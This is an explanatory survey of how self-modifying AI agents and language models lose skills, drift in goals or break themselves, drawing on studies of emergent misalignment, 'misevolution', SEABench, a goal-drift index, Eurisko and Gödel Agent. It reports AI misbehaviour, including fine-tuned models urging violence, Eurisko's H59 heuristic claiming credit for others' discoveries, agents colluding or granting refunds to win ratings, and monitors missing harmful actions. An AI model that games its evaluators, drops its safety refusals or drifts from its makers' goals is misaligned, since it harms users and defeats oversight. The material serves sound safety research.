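In Yu and colleagues' experiment, adding new skills to the agent's library harmed its older abilities in two ways. When the library was full, the agent deleted the skills it used least. As it moved from geometry to number theory, it stopped using many of its geometry skills and eventually deleted them. Even before any deletion, new skills took up more and more of the places in the prompt, which left fewer for old ones.

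Crowding can cause large losses even when the agent hasn't deleted or altered any skills. Suppose an agent looks up the three entries that best match its task, and each irrelevant entry has a 1% chance of ranking above the right one. With 100 irrelevant entries, the right one is among the top three about 92% of the time. With 300, this falls to about 42%.

Deleting the least-used skills reduces crowding but can remove the wrong ones. Suppose the bakery assistant has a procedure for rerouting vans when the river floods, which it needs twice a year. In December it writes dozens of procedures for Christmas orders and uses them every day. By January it has deleted the flood procedure, and nobody notices until the next flood. It would be safer to delete the skills that help least when they are needed, but the agent would have to keep testing skills it rarely uses.

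The measured losses were modest. After all three subjects, preservation improved scores by 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the subject and model. Modern language models can do much school mathematics without stored procedures, which may have limited the harm. An agent that depends on its library for facts the model can't know, such as a customer's delivery rules, could lose much more.

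### Which changes stay local

Most changes to a network do far less damage than removing a super weight. Subramanian and colleagues cite 2023 research in which pretrained models could lose 30–50% of their weights without retraining before performance collapsed. Models often survive merging as well. *Model soups*, an earlier paper cited in *Souper-Model* (2025), reports that averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models improves accuracy.

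Many updates also cause no measurable loss. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model new facts through stories and questions that require several steps of reasoning. The model's MMLU score didn't fall, and when it learned the facts in five batches, it forgot only a little of the earlier ones. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) concludes that learning doesn't have to cause forgetting. A model with enough spare capacity can largely prevent it by also training on text it generates itself, which keeps its general behaviour close to what it was. Most of these experiments taught a single new task to models with at most 46 million weights, so they are weak evidence about a large model that updates itself hundreds of times.

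Results like these show that changing the weights doesn't always harm something else. But an unchanged score doesn't establish that an update was harmless, because Anand's edits left the MMLU score unchanged too. The results also don't cover a model's values, which narrow training can change.

How far a change spreads depends mainly on what else uses the changed part.

| Change | Does it stay local? |
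|---|---|
| Replacing a tool that only one routine calls | Yes, if the new tool accepts the same inputs and returns the same kind of result |
| Storing new facts outside the weights | Yes, as long as the system looks them up only when they apply |
| Adding a memory or skill | At first, but it can later displace other entries or turn up in the wrong task |
| Rewriting a general prompt or workflow | No, because the agent uses it for every task |
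| Making one small update to the weights | Often, if it avoids the few critical weights and the directions that other abilities need |
| Making hundreds of updates to the weights | Rarely, unless the method protects earlier knowledge |

An agent can change its planner's prompt without affecting its evaluator if each has its own prompt, even if both use the same language model. Changing the model's weights can affect both, so the agent has to run its evaluator on a copy of the model with the old weights to keep it unaffected.

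## Does a change meant to improve skill alter the goals?

An AI that runs its evaluator on the old weights can still approve a change that alters its goals, because most evaluators measure only skill. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly found that narrow training, or learning from past work, can make language models behave less safely on tasks nobody meant to affect. It is harder to tell whether their goals have changed, because a lost skill, a misleading memory or a badly built tool can produce the same behaviour.

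### Three routes to a changed goal

Suppose the bakery assistant's prompt tells it to deliver on time and keep drivers within the speed limit.

The assistant may alter the stated goal. While shortening its prompt to save space, it deletes the part about the speed limit.

The words in the prompt may also stay the same while the assistant interprets them differently. For example, after an update to its weights, it might count a delivery as on time if the van left the depot on time. Asking the assistant to sort twenty past deliveries into on-time and late ones will reveal this change, which comparing the old and new prompts would miss.

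A habit may instead override a goal that the assistant still states and understands. For example, the assistant may have saved hundreds of fast routes that customers praised, and it may copy them without checking how fast the drivers had to go. It still sorts past deliveries correctly and can explain the speed rule, so the problem appears only in its plans.

The problems also need different repairs. Restoring the old prompt brings back a deleted rule but doesn't correct a misreading, which requires restoring the old weights. Deleting the records may remove the habit. These problems are harder to tell apart when the habit comes from training, because a model's weights store its values and habits together, with nothing to mark which is which.

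### Small accidents in how an AI revises itself

Omohundro's careful agent judges every change by a single utility function. Yudkowsky and Soares instead expect training to leave an AI with many preferences, some of them in conflict. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, another page on their book's website, they describe such an AI revising itself and settling those conflicts by its present preferences rather than by what its makers intended.

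Natural selection shaped people to spread their genes, yet people who reflect on their lives would rather love a few children than spend all their time donating sperm or eggs. Knowing why they evolved as they did doesn't make them want to spread their genes as widely as possible. An AI could likewise understand exactly what goals its makers intended and still have no reason to adopt them.

Which of an AI's preferences survive may depend on accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their adult philosophy to one thought they had around age six, and who doubt that the same thought would have had the same effect on another day. Their main example for an AI is curiosity, an impulse to explore that is a rough substitute for calculating how useful new information would be. An AI that learns to do the calculation may delete the impulse, unless it happens to be fond of the impulse.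 Two AIs that differ only in that fondness could end up valuing very different things.

An AI has a reason to correct overconfident predictions about experiments, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. It has no such reason to give up a goal it has acquired. If it wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall, for example, keeping that desire leads to more of them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's preferences to settle eventually into a state that the AI no longer wants to change.

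The argument makes such divergence plausible but doesn't show how common it would be. It rests on analogy and a few people's memories. But Yudkowsky and Soares also mention people who came to care about slavery after first dismissing it, which suggests that reflection can lead different minds to the same conclusion, at least if they have as much in common as humans do. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that has a fixed utility function and foresees the effects of its changes, because Everitt and colleagues proved that such an agent will keep serving that function. It applies to systems more like today's language models, whose goals nobody has written down. Researchers could test it on such systems by letting copies of one system revise themselves under slightly different conditions and measuring how much their choices diverge.

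### How imperfect choices can compound

An agent with one clear goal may still drift if it chooses imperfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, took the model that Everitt and colleagues used, in which an agent can change its decision rule at every step, and gave the agent flaws. The agent earns between 0 and 1 unit of utility per step, and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, so it can earn at most 1/(1 − γ) in total. They study four flaws:

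- an ε-optimiser has correct knowledge but may settle for a plan worth up to ε less than the best one;
- a misaligned agent chooses perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at any step;
- an ignorant agent chooses perfectly, but the probabilities it gives to what it will observe next are wrong by up to ε;
- an impatient agent chooses perfectly, but discounts the future too heavily.

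Only the ε-optimiser gets worse over time. Suppose someone assesses it at step t and counts that step in full. The expected loss from then on can be as large as

min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

When the agent plans at the start, it discounts a loss of δ from step t onwards to γ^(t−1) × δ. It may overlook any loss with a discounted value below ε, so the loss it can overlook grows exponentially with t, up to the most it can lose.

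Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the agent can earn at most 10, and the permitted error ε is 0.1, or 1% of that maximum. The agent adopts a chain of decision rules that do useful work for 44 steps and nothing afterwards. Valued from the start, everything after step 44 is worth 0.9⁴⁴ × 10 ≈ 0.097, so this plan is within the permitted error. But anyone relying on the agent at step 45 loses all 10 units.

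| γ | Permitted error, as a share of the most the agent can earn | Useful steps before it may stop working altogether |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 44 |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 66 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 459 |

Making the agent ten times more accurate adds only 22 steps, whereas making it more patient adds hundreds.

The loss from limited knowledge doesn't grow over time. With γ = 0.9, an agent whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step loses at most 2 × 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.2 units, no matter when it is assessed. If instead its probabilities are wrong by up to 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65 units. Such an agent still picks the best plan according to its own nearly correct estimates, so it never accepts a new rule that it judges to be worse.

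The exponential result depends mainly on discounting. If the agent ran for a fixed time and counted every step equally, its expected loss from any later step could not exceed ε. Discounting does no harm if the agent's owners really care that much less about the future, but it becomes a problem when designers use it only to make planning easier and still want good results years later.

Tětek and colleagues also assume that the agent can rewrite itself completely at any step, that nobody corrects it and that its errors are the most harmful ones allowed. They don't predict that every such agent will decline this badly. They compare it with agents that can't modify themselves, but they require those agents to stay within ε of the best in every situation they meet. A fixed program with a timer that stops it at step 45 would do just as much damage, but it breaks that requirement, so the comparison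 excludes it.

The reassuring result about limited knowledge also requires the error to be small everywhere, which is a strong condition. The bakery evaluator that counts a missing report as zero minutes late is right about most deliveries but badly wrong about the rest, so the bound would guarantee little. The model also measures misalignment only by lost value, so it can't distinguish an agent that has stopped caring about its work from one that has forgotten how to do it.

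### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's finished model GPT-4o using only examples of insecure computer code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

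The effect was real, but its rate differed between two sets of questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original rate was 20% on eight questions that the researchers had picked for their interesting answers, and 6% on the 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 unfinished sentences. In one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code would "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code would "track them down and confront them with a gun". GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open models did so in both of their training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters.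 Three other open models became misaligned in one of the two runs.

Training on reckless medical advice had a stronger effect and made all 12 open models score worse. Many of the test sentences concern harm and safety, though, so the lower scores partly reflect what the training taught directly. Seven of the 12 also did worse on a separate test of truthfulness.

Domingues and colleagues tried to separate changed behaviour from lost skill. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of bad examples and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They removed any item on the same subject as the training. For 12 of the sets, they also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers, and those models barely changed. They scored each behaviour by the formula

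shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5, half of the possible increase.

The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost skill. But lost skill can't fully explain the shifts. Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much ability, 5.9 points, and shifted by only 0.217, while Llama-3.3-70B lost 1.7 points and shifted by 0.306.

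Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and its shift, but Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more vulnerable. The findings may be compatible, because the correlation in Schreiber and Goldstein's study comes mostly from models above 200 billion parameters, and the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested has 70 billion.

An AI that trains itself is unlikely to study insecure code on purpose, but it might learn to exploit flaws in how its tasks are scored, a common result of training for high scores. Domingues and colleagues cite 2025 studies in which this kind of cheating also produced emergent misalignment, even when the tasks were harmless.

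### A new character or a spreading habit?

Some researchers think the training gives the model a villain's character, which then affects its answers on every subject. That would come close to changing its goals. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue instead that the bad behaviour spreads to questions that resemble the training examples.

Researchers measured how close each of 822 questions lay to the training examples inside the original model, then scored how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, so answers tended to be less harmful the further a question was from the training examples. When the researchers instead instructed the original models to act evil, without fine-tuning, the average correlation was close to zero, because these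 models behaved badly in general rather than mainly on questions close to the training examples.

The form of the examples also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. If a model had adopted a new goal because of the examples' content, changing their form should have had less effect.

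*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the other account. It reports that the broad misbehaviour depends on a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning. Suppressing these directions throughout the training cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned made it misbehave.

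Both accounts may be partly right. Training could strengthen a character the model already knows how to play, and similarity to the training could determine when that character appears. But Li and colleagues have evidence against a single misaligned character shared across models. They took the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%.

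A goal can be active only in some settings, so a dependence on similarity doesn't settle whether the model has one. Stronger evidence would come from a model that seeks the same outcome by different means, gives up something to get it and keeps seeking it when the wording changes. Most of these experiments score single answers, so they can't show any of this.

### Agents that learn from ordinary work

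In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for harm in agents that update their own weights, memory, tools or workflow, and that nobody had trained on bad examples. They called the harmful drift they found "misevolution".

In tests of changes to weights, models that had learned by setting and solving their own coding problems all became less safe, even though the problems contained nothing openly harmful. An agent trained to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

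In the memory test, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised its experience over three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. In the workflow test, a program improved an agent's routine over 20 rounds to raise its coding score. The researchers then asked both agents for malicious code. Finally, they tried adding a short reminder to each, telling the memory agent to treat its memories as references only and the workflow agent to attend to safety when choosing between answers.

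| Part that changed | Response to requests for malicious code | Before | After | After with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful code succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful code succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The workflow result can probably be explained without a change of goals. The improved routine produces three answers and chooses one, and Shao and colleagues found that it tends to prefer the most detailed. If the model refuses 36.3% of the time on each attempt, and the routine picks any real answer over a refusal, the routine will refuse only when all three attempts are refusals. If the attempts are independent, that happens 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. The model may be just as likely to refuse on each attempt as before, but the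 routine now gives it three chances to answer.

Memory produced something closer to an overriding habit. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved stably for 50 rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models invented work histories in sales, service, medicine and finance. Several of the models then chose what had earned praise over what the user or the business needed in more than 60% of cases, while none did so without a history. The researchers wrote the histories to elicit this behaviour, so the figure doesn't estimate how often it would happen in real work.

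The tool experiments mostly measure poor judgement, which an agent can show while its goals stay the same. Agents built on eight models wrote a tool for a harmless task and then had a chance to reuse it where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of cases ended unsafely, because either the tool had a flaw or the agent applied it carelessly.

### The Alignment Tipping Process

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied how rewards affect an agent's habits in *Alignment Tipping Process*. The agents' weights stay the same, and only the record of past choices and rewards in the prompt grows. The "tipping" in the title happens when this record influences the agent's behavior more than its training does.

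In one experiment, a model can solve mathematics problems directly, which deducts 0.2 units from its score, or with a coding tool, which deducts 0.7. A correct answer adds 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The tool is therefore worth using if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem (0.5 / 5.0) or about 42 on an easy one (0.5 / 1.2).

Han and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use the tool, then gave it a growing history of easy problems and tested it on hard ones. Over five rounds, one trained version's use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The untrained version's accuracy fell less, from 54.8% to 50.3%. The reward for hard problems never changed, but the agent applied a habit that suited easy problems to hard ones and earned less reward as a result.

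In another experiment, eight agents decide at the same time whether to collude. If enough do, each colluder's capital grows by 20%. If too few do, the colluders lose 20% and everyone else's capital stays the same. Han and colleagues had trained some of the agents not to collude. When four colluders were enough to succeed, this training cut the initial rate of collusion from 76.8% to 35.7% at best, but the rate rose again once colluders gained capital. In one run, the number of colluders went from five to seven to eight. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion fell, often almost to zero.

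This is weaker evidence of changed goals than it looks. An agent whose only goal was to increase its capital would collude whenever it estimated the chance of success at above one half, the point where colluding breaks even (0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1). Watching others succeed would raise its estimate past that point without changing its goal. The experiment does show that agents trained against collusion began to collude when experience made it look profitable, which may be just as bad for the people relying on them as a change in goals.

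### SEABench

The misevolution study compared agents before and after they evolved, which leaves open whether a particular failure came from a particular update. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) runs each test on a pair of agents, one that has learned from earlier tasks and one that hasn't. The agents act as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences, the learning agent does five ordinary tasks and may update either its instructions, its memory procedures or its tools and skills. The researchers then stop it from updating and give it five more tasks, which it can complete safely but in which a habit from the first five could do harm.

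Learning raised the share of test tasks that agents completed from 35.7% to 47.2%. It also led to safety failures in 316 of 720 tests (43.9%). The agents that hadn't learned had none, because Das and colleagues searched for tests that only the learning agents would fail. Over all 3,435 attempts in the search, the learning agents failed 1,105 times (32.2%) and the others 833 times (24.3%). Only the learning agent failed in 514 attempts, and only the other one in 242.

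Overall, learning made failures about a third more common, though it sometimes prevented them. These figures come from tests designed to find failures, so they are weak evidence of how often an assistant would fail in daily use.

The failures took different forms in different parts:

- In the instructions, a new rule that began with "always" could take priority over an earlier safety rule. This alters the stated goal, although the old words are still there.
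- In memory, updates dropped the context that had limited where a piece of information applied, and the agent used it elsewhere.
- Tools and skills failed most often, in 55.8% of the selected tests, against 38.8% for instructions and 37.1% for memory. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request instead of by default.

An agent with good intentions could call that tool and leak private data without noticing, so checking its goals would not reveal the problem.

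### Measuring drift

A self-modifying AI would benefit from a number that warned it when its goals were moving. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose the Goal Drift Index, which compares a model's current answer with its first one:

GDI = 0.38 × change in meaning + 0.29 × change in distribution + 0.21 × change in structure + 0.12 × change in vocabulary

Change in meaning is the distance between numerical representations of the two answers, and change in distribution is the difference between recent answers as a group and the early ones. Structure covers features such as length and lists. Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights to examples that people had labelled as drifting or not, and set the alarm threshold at 0.44.

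In one test of safeguards against goal drift, Qwen3-8B revised its answers to 189 coding, mathematics and factual questions for up to 20 rounds. Answers improved by 18.3% on coding and 16.8% on mathematics, and the index of goal drift averaged 0.335. However, the model's weights stayed the same, and each "improvement" was a new prompt asking for a better answer. The experiment also had no comparison group without the safeguards, so it can't show that they kept the drift low.

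The index mainly measures how different two answers look. If an assistant adopts a new report format, the changes might be 0.3 in meaning, 0.3 in distribution, 0.9 in structure and 0.7 in vocabulary, giving an index of 0.47, which sets off the alarm. If the assistant instead changes "the brakes failed inspection" to "the brakes passed inspection", the same four measures might be 0.02, 0.02, 0 and 0.05, giving an index of about 0.02.

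The results show this weakness. On the factual questions, Sahoo and colleagues used separate checks to find 170 broken rules, 91 of them fabrications, but the index for those questions averaged 0.354, well below the alarm level. They acknowledge that the index also cannot detect faults in the starting model, because it treats the first answer as the standard. The index may be useful for deciding which answers a person should read, but a low score is not evidence that the goals are intact.

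A better test would put the system in situations where the old goal and a likely replacement would lead to different actions, and where it has the skill to do either. For the bakery assistant, that could be a choice between a route that arrives on time and one where lateness goes unreported. Someone has to guess the replacement goal in advance, which is easy for a known shortcut but hard for a goal that emerged by accident.

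### Where safety held or came back

Several systems kept their trained behavior under pressure. In a bargaining game, Han and colleagues assigned eight agents to push a shared value up or down. Agents trained to keep to their roles rarely broke them over six rounds, while untrained agents did so more and more often. Among the models that Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned, Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed on any of the 13 sets. Domingues and colleagues suspect that the model's unusual design may be the reason, because their training method reached the attention tables in only 16 of its 64 layers, so a more thorough method might have changed it.

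Stopping the training early also helped. In five of the seven runs where insecure code made an open model misaligned, Schreiber and Goldstein found an earlier point at which the model had learned at least 90% of the task but showed no significant misalignment. No such point existed when the training data was reckless medical advice. They couldn't inspect intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but training it much more slowly removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

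In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the schedule of a narrow training run and found no strong run that fitted the training examples equally well and behaved better elsewhere. This doesn't necessarily contradict the benefit of stopping early, which may come from learning the examples less thoroughly.

Most later repairs worked only partially. Shao and colleagues gave a self-trained model extra safety training, which raised its share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. Warning one model to check outside software for danger raised its refusals of malicious tools from 7.3% to 69.0%, so it could already recognise much of the danger. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before the agent acts. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones.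 It did worst on tools, where it caught only 54.8%, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool.

Some repairs may only hide the problem. Domingues and colleagues cite 2026 research in which treated models passed the standard tests but misbehaved again when the context contained a particular trigger.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a repair that raised a model's honesty score above its original level but only partly reversed its misalignment. Training on risky financial advice had raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and cut its honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Pushing the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty raised that score to between 74.6% and 79.4%, but 21–24% of its answers were still misaligned. Someone who tested only honesty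 would have concluded that the model was better than before the training. The repair also used a direction taken from the original model, so an AI that had overwritten its only copy of that model could not have made it.

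## Can the change stop the system from running?

A system can't undo a harmful change by itself if it has stopped running or its updater has broken. The risk of either failure depends on which part the system changes and how it installs the change.

### The pointer problem

A processor runs a program one instruction at a time, using a pointer that records where in memory the next instruction is. It doesn't check whether that instruction still belongs to the version of the program it started with. If a program overwrites its own instructions, the processor can end up running a mixture of old and new code, which may fail even if both versions are sound.

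Suppose the bakery assistant's updater has four lines, and the assistant wants to add a fifth that saves a backup first. The updater copies the new version into memory line by line, overwriting its own old lines.

| Line | Old updater | New updater | Memory when the update goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the file with the new version | Save a backup | Save a backup |
| 2 | Copy the file's next line over the same line in memory | Open the file with the new version | Open the file with the new version |
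| 3 | If any lines are left, go to line 2 | Copy the file's next line over the same line in memory | If any lines are left, go to line 2 |
| 4 | Close the file and finish | If any lines are left, go to line 3 | Close the file and finish |
| 5 | | Close the file and finish | |

The updater opens the file, copies the new line 1 and goes back to line 2 to copy the next one. It then overwrites line 2, the line that does the copying, with an instruction to open the file. The old line 3 sends the processor back to line 2, which opens the file again from the beginning. Some lines are always left to copy, so the updater reopens the file forever. Testing the new version separately wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the new version has no fault.

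The updater could avoid this by copying the whole new version into an empty part of memory and then moving the pointer there in one step. The old version stays intact until the switch, but the assistant then faces the risks of handing over to a copy.

A program can't easily keep its changes away from the pointer, because the pointer will have moved by the time the program finds it. A modern computer may also run several parts of a program at once, each with its own pointer. But a program can know roughly which of its parts are running, so the bakery assistant can replace its planner while no one is planning a route. It can't replace its updater this way, because the updater has to run to install anything.

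A program stuck in an endless loop also can't recover on its own. While the processor repeats lines 2 and 3, it never reaches any check the assistant placed elsewhere in the same sequence of instructions. Something outside the loop has to interrupt it, such as a hardware timer or the outer program that imposes a time limit in *Hyperagents*.

### Why some part has to stay fixed

*Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) gives a philosophical argument for a similar requirement in any self-modification. Perrier reasons that one part always modifies another, so the part making the change must stay unmodified at least while the change lasts. Perrier calls whatever stays fixed a "supplement", a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida.

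Perrier puts this into algebra. A system's possible states form a vector space, and three operators act on them: U updates the system, D tells things apart (as an evaluator does), and R represents the system to itself. For any two operators, the commutator

[U, D] = UD − DU

is zero if their order makes no difference. Suppose D keeps every state that passes a self-test and removes the rest. If updates always turn passing states into passing ones and failing states into failing ones, the system can test before or after updating and get the same result. If an update turns a passing state into a failing one, the order matters. Testing first lets the state through, and updating first leads the test to remove it. A supplement is anything that commutes with U in this way.

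Perrier then proves that if a system builds its picture of itself out of D, the commutator [U, R] is a sum of terms that each contain [U, D]. An update that disturbs how the system tells things apart will therefore also disturb its picture of itself, unless the terms cancel.

These results are about whether a changed system still counts as the same system, so they don't give the chance of a crash. Their starting point is more useful to an engineer. It matches the pointer problem and applies to evaluators as well as updaters. Perrier notes that several existing designs keep something fixed. The Gödel machine has a fixed background for its proofs that a change is beneficial, and systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine have fixed benchmarks.

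The fixed part can be different for each change. Suppose the bakery assistant has two updaters, A and B. A replaces B, and then the new B replaces A. One updater stayed fixed during each change, but both originals have now been replaced. Taking turns this way solves the pointer problem but doesn't make the changes safe. If the new B is faulty, it may damage A while replacing it, and then neither can repair the other. Before the new B replaces A, the assistant should have it install something unimportant and use A to check the result.

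### What Eurisko did to its own code

Lenat's Eurisko could access almost all of its own machinery. It stored each concept as a record with labelled slots, one of which rated the concept's worth from 0 to 1,000 (Lenat, 1983, *EURISKO*). It stored its heuristics, or rules of thumb, in the same form, so a heuristic that modified concepts could also modify heuristics.

Lenat stored the program's main control loop this way too. The loop chose a topic, then a task, then a heuristic to apply. He hoped Eurisko would learn to improve the loop, but its changes "always resulted in bugs". He attributed this to Eurisko's poor grasp of programming and learning.

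Eurisko also edited other parts of its code. It was written in Lisp, which has two tests for whether two things are the same. EQ is fast but accepts only the very same object in memory, while EQUAL also accepts a separate copy with the same contents. Eurisko identified EQ as a stricter version of EQUAL and tried replacing EQUAL with EQ. This occasionally improved the program, but most of these replacements were bugs.

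Eurisko analysed the difference between the two tests further and arrived at the concept of Lisp's atoms, the basic symbols from which the language builds larger structures. It could then overwrite data attached to the atoms and destroy the environment it was running in. Lenat found this hard to prevent. A program that can edit only its own rules can't do this kind of damage, but Eurisko could also reach the underlying layer that every rule needed to run, including any rule that might have repaired the damage.

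Lenat concluded that a large program is in "a kind of unstable equilibrium", so a random change will probably break it. His program Eurisko produced useful heuristics much more often when it edited small pieces of code whose purpose it knew. At first, each heuristic had one block of code for its conditions and another for its actions, some of them more than a page long, and Eurisko's changes to them gave terrible results. Over six years, Lenat divided these blocks among many specialised slots, and the average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3. For example, the slot for creating new concepts held a series of calls in a standard format, which should take about ten seconds per concept.

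Small pieces with a known format should also reduce the risk of a halt, because the program can reject an edit that has the wrong form or takes far too long. Eurisko kept records of how long each function usually took, and Lenat says these let it notice when it might be in an endless loop. He doesn't give crash rates for the two designs, and he was mainly interested in whether the new heuristics were any good.

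### The rules that Lenat had to control

One of Eurisko's first new heuristics, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues found that it did no useful work. Whenever another heuristic produced a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The program kept running, but its evaluator was rating a useless rule highly.

Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly difficult to stop because he had set out to make all of Eurisko open to change, and its heuristics had full access to the code, including any safeguard he might add. To keep the scores accurate, he eventually put a small amount of code in a protected level that the rest of the system couldn't modify.

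Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and Eurisko should delete them. It was machine-made too, and was one of the first that Eurisko deleted. If it had survived longer, Eurisko could have lost most of what it had learned. That would have been a severe loss of capability, but the heuristics that people wrote would have remained.

Eurisko corrected some errors without help. It once loosened a heuristic called H12 by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it wasn't useful any more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics against making the same kind of change. It eventually kept two of them in some form.

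But Lenat also discarded bad heuristics himself. He did this after roughly every 12 hours of computing, during the 1,300 hours that Eurisko spent designing fleets for a war game. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the program's victory in a 1981 tournament. Eurisko's record therefore gives little idea of how long it would have kept working without him.

Some retellings go beyond what Lenat reported. In one popular version, Eurisko notices that human-written rules are better than machine-made ones, adopts a rule to delete the machine-made ones, and deletes that rule first. Lenat says only that the rule arose during an ill-advised experiment and was among the first deleted, so Eurisko may have deleted others before it.

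The critics in the debate about testing said that Eurisko sometimes disabled itself until its programmer restarted it. Lenat's paper describes no heuristic that halted the program, though destroying the Lisp environment would have had much the same effect. The closest report is by a journalist, Johnson (1984), whose *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* mentions mutant heuristics that did little except trigger themselves repeatedly, which put the program in an infinite loop. The critics' general point is fair, but neither account includes how often this happened.

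Researchers may now be able to run Eurisko many times without a person removing bad rules, and count the failures. White_Flame describes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* how a search of public archives turned up Lenat's files from Stanford, though retellings describe Eurisko's source code as lost. According to seveno4, in *EURISKO*, the program runs again on Medley Interlisp, a modern version of the Lisp system it used.

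### How Gödel Agent rewrites itself while running

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, did count failures in a system built around a language model. Their agent has a policy π, which is its method for solving tasks, and a learning algorithm I, which improves the policy. In most earlier systems the learning algorithm stayed the same, but Gödel Agent updates both:

πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g)

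Here r is the agent's latest score and g is the goal people gave it, such as solving mathematics problems as accurately as possible. The current learning algorithm is one of its own inputs, so it can write its own replacement.

In each round, the language model chooses among four basic actions: reading the agent's code, testing the policy, rewriting code and starting another round. The agent makes its changes by "monkey patching", which means replacing parts of a program in memory while it runs.

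This avoids the mixture of old and new lines that trapped the bakery updater. The agent runs in Python, where a function's name works like a label that the program can move to a new function. A call already in progress finishes with the old instructions, and the next call uses the new ones. If the agent's main function were an ordinary loop, it would keep repeating its old instructions. Yin and colleagues therefore made it call itself to begin each new round, so every round can start with the latest version.

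The new version may still contain an error. When an action fails, the agent's error handler stops the current sequence and passes the error message to the next round. The language model can then take the error into account, but only if the next round can start.

### What happened in 100 trials

Yin and colleagues ran 100 trials in which the agent tried to improve its performance on MGSM, a set of math problems in several languages. They used GPT-3.5 for all their tests, which was already an old model in 2024.

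| Outcome | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| The agent stopped unexpectedly | 4% |
| Performance fell temporarily during the trial | 92% |
| The agent ended with a worse policy than it started with | 14% |

The shares add up to 110% because a trial can have more than one of these outcomes. At least ten trials ended worse than they began without stopping unexpectedly, so a system that keeps running isn't necessarily recovering. But in at least 78 trials, performance fell at some point and the agent still finished no worse than it started. Finishing no worse than the start is a low standard. In the main experiment, the starting method solved only 28.0% of the problems and the improved agent solved 64.2%, so a trial that climbed to 60% and fell back to 30% would still meet it.

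The unexpected stops typically came after the agent modified its own improvement module in a way that made further self-improvement impossible. One would expect this kind of failure from the pointer problem, even though the agent's method of installing changes avoids that problem. The next round of improvement can correct the wrong answers that a bad policy produces, but a bad improvement module can prevent that round from running.

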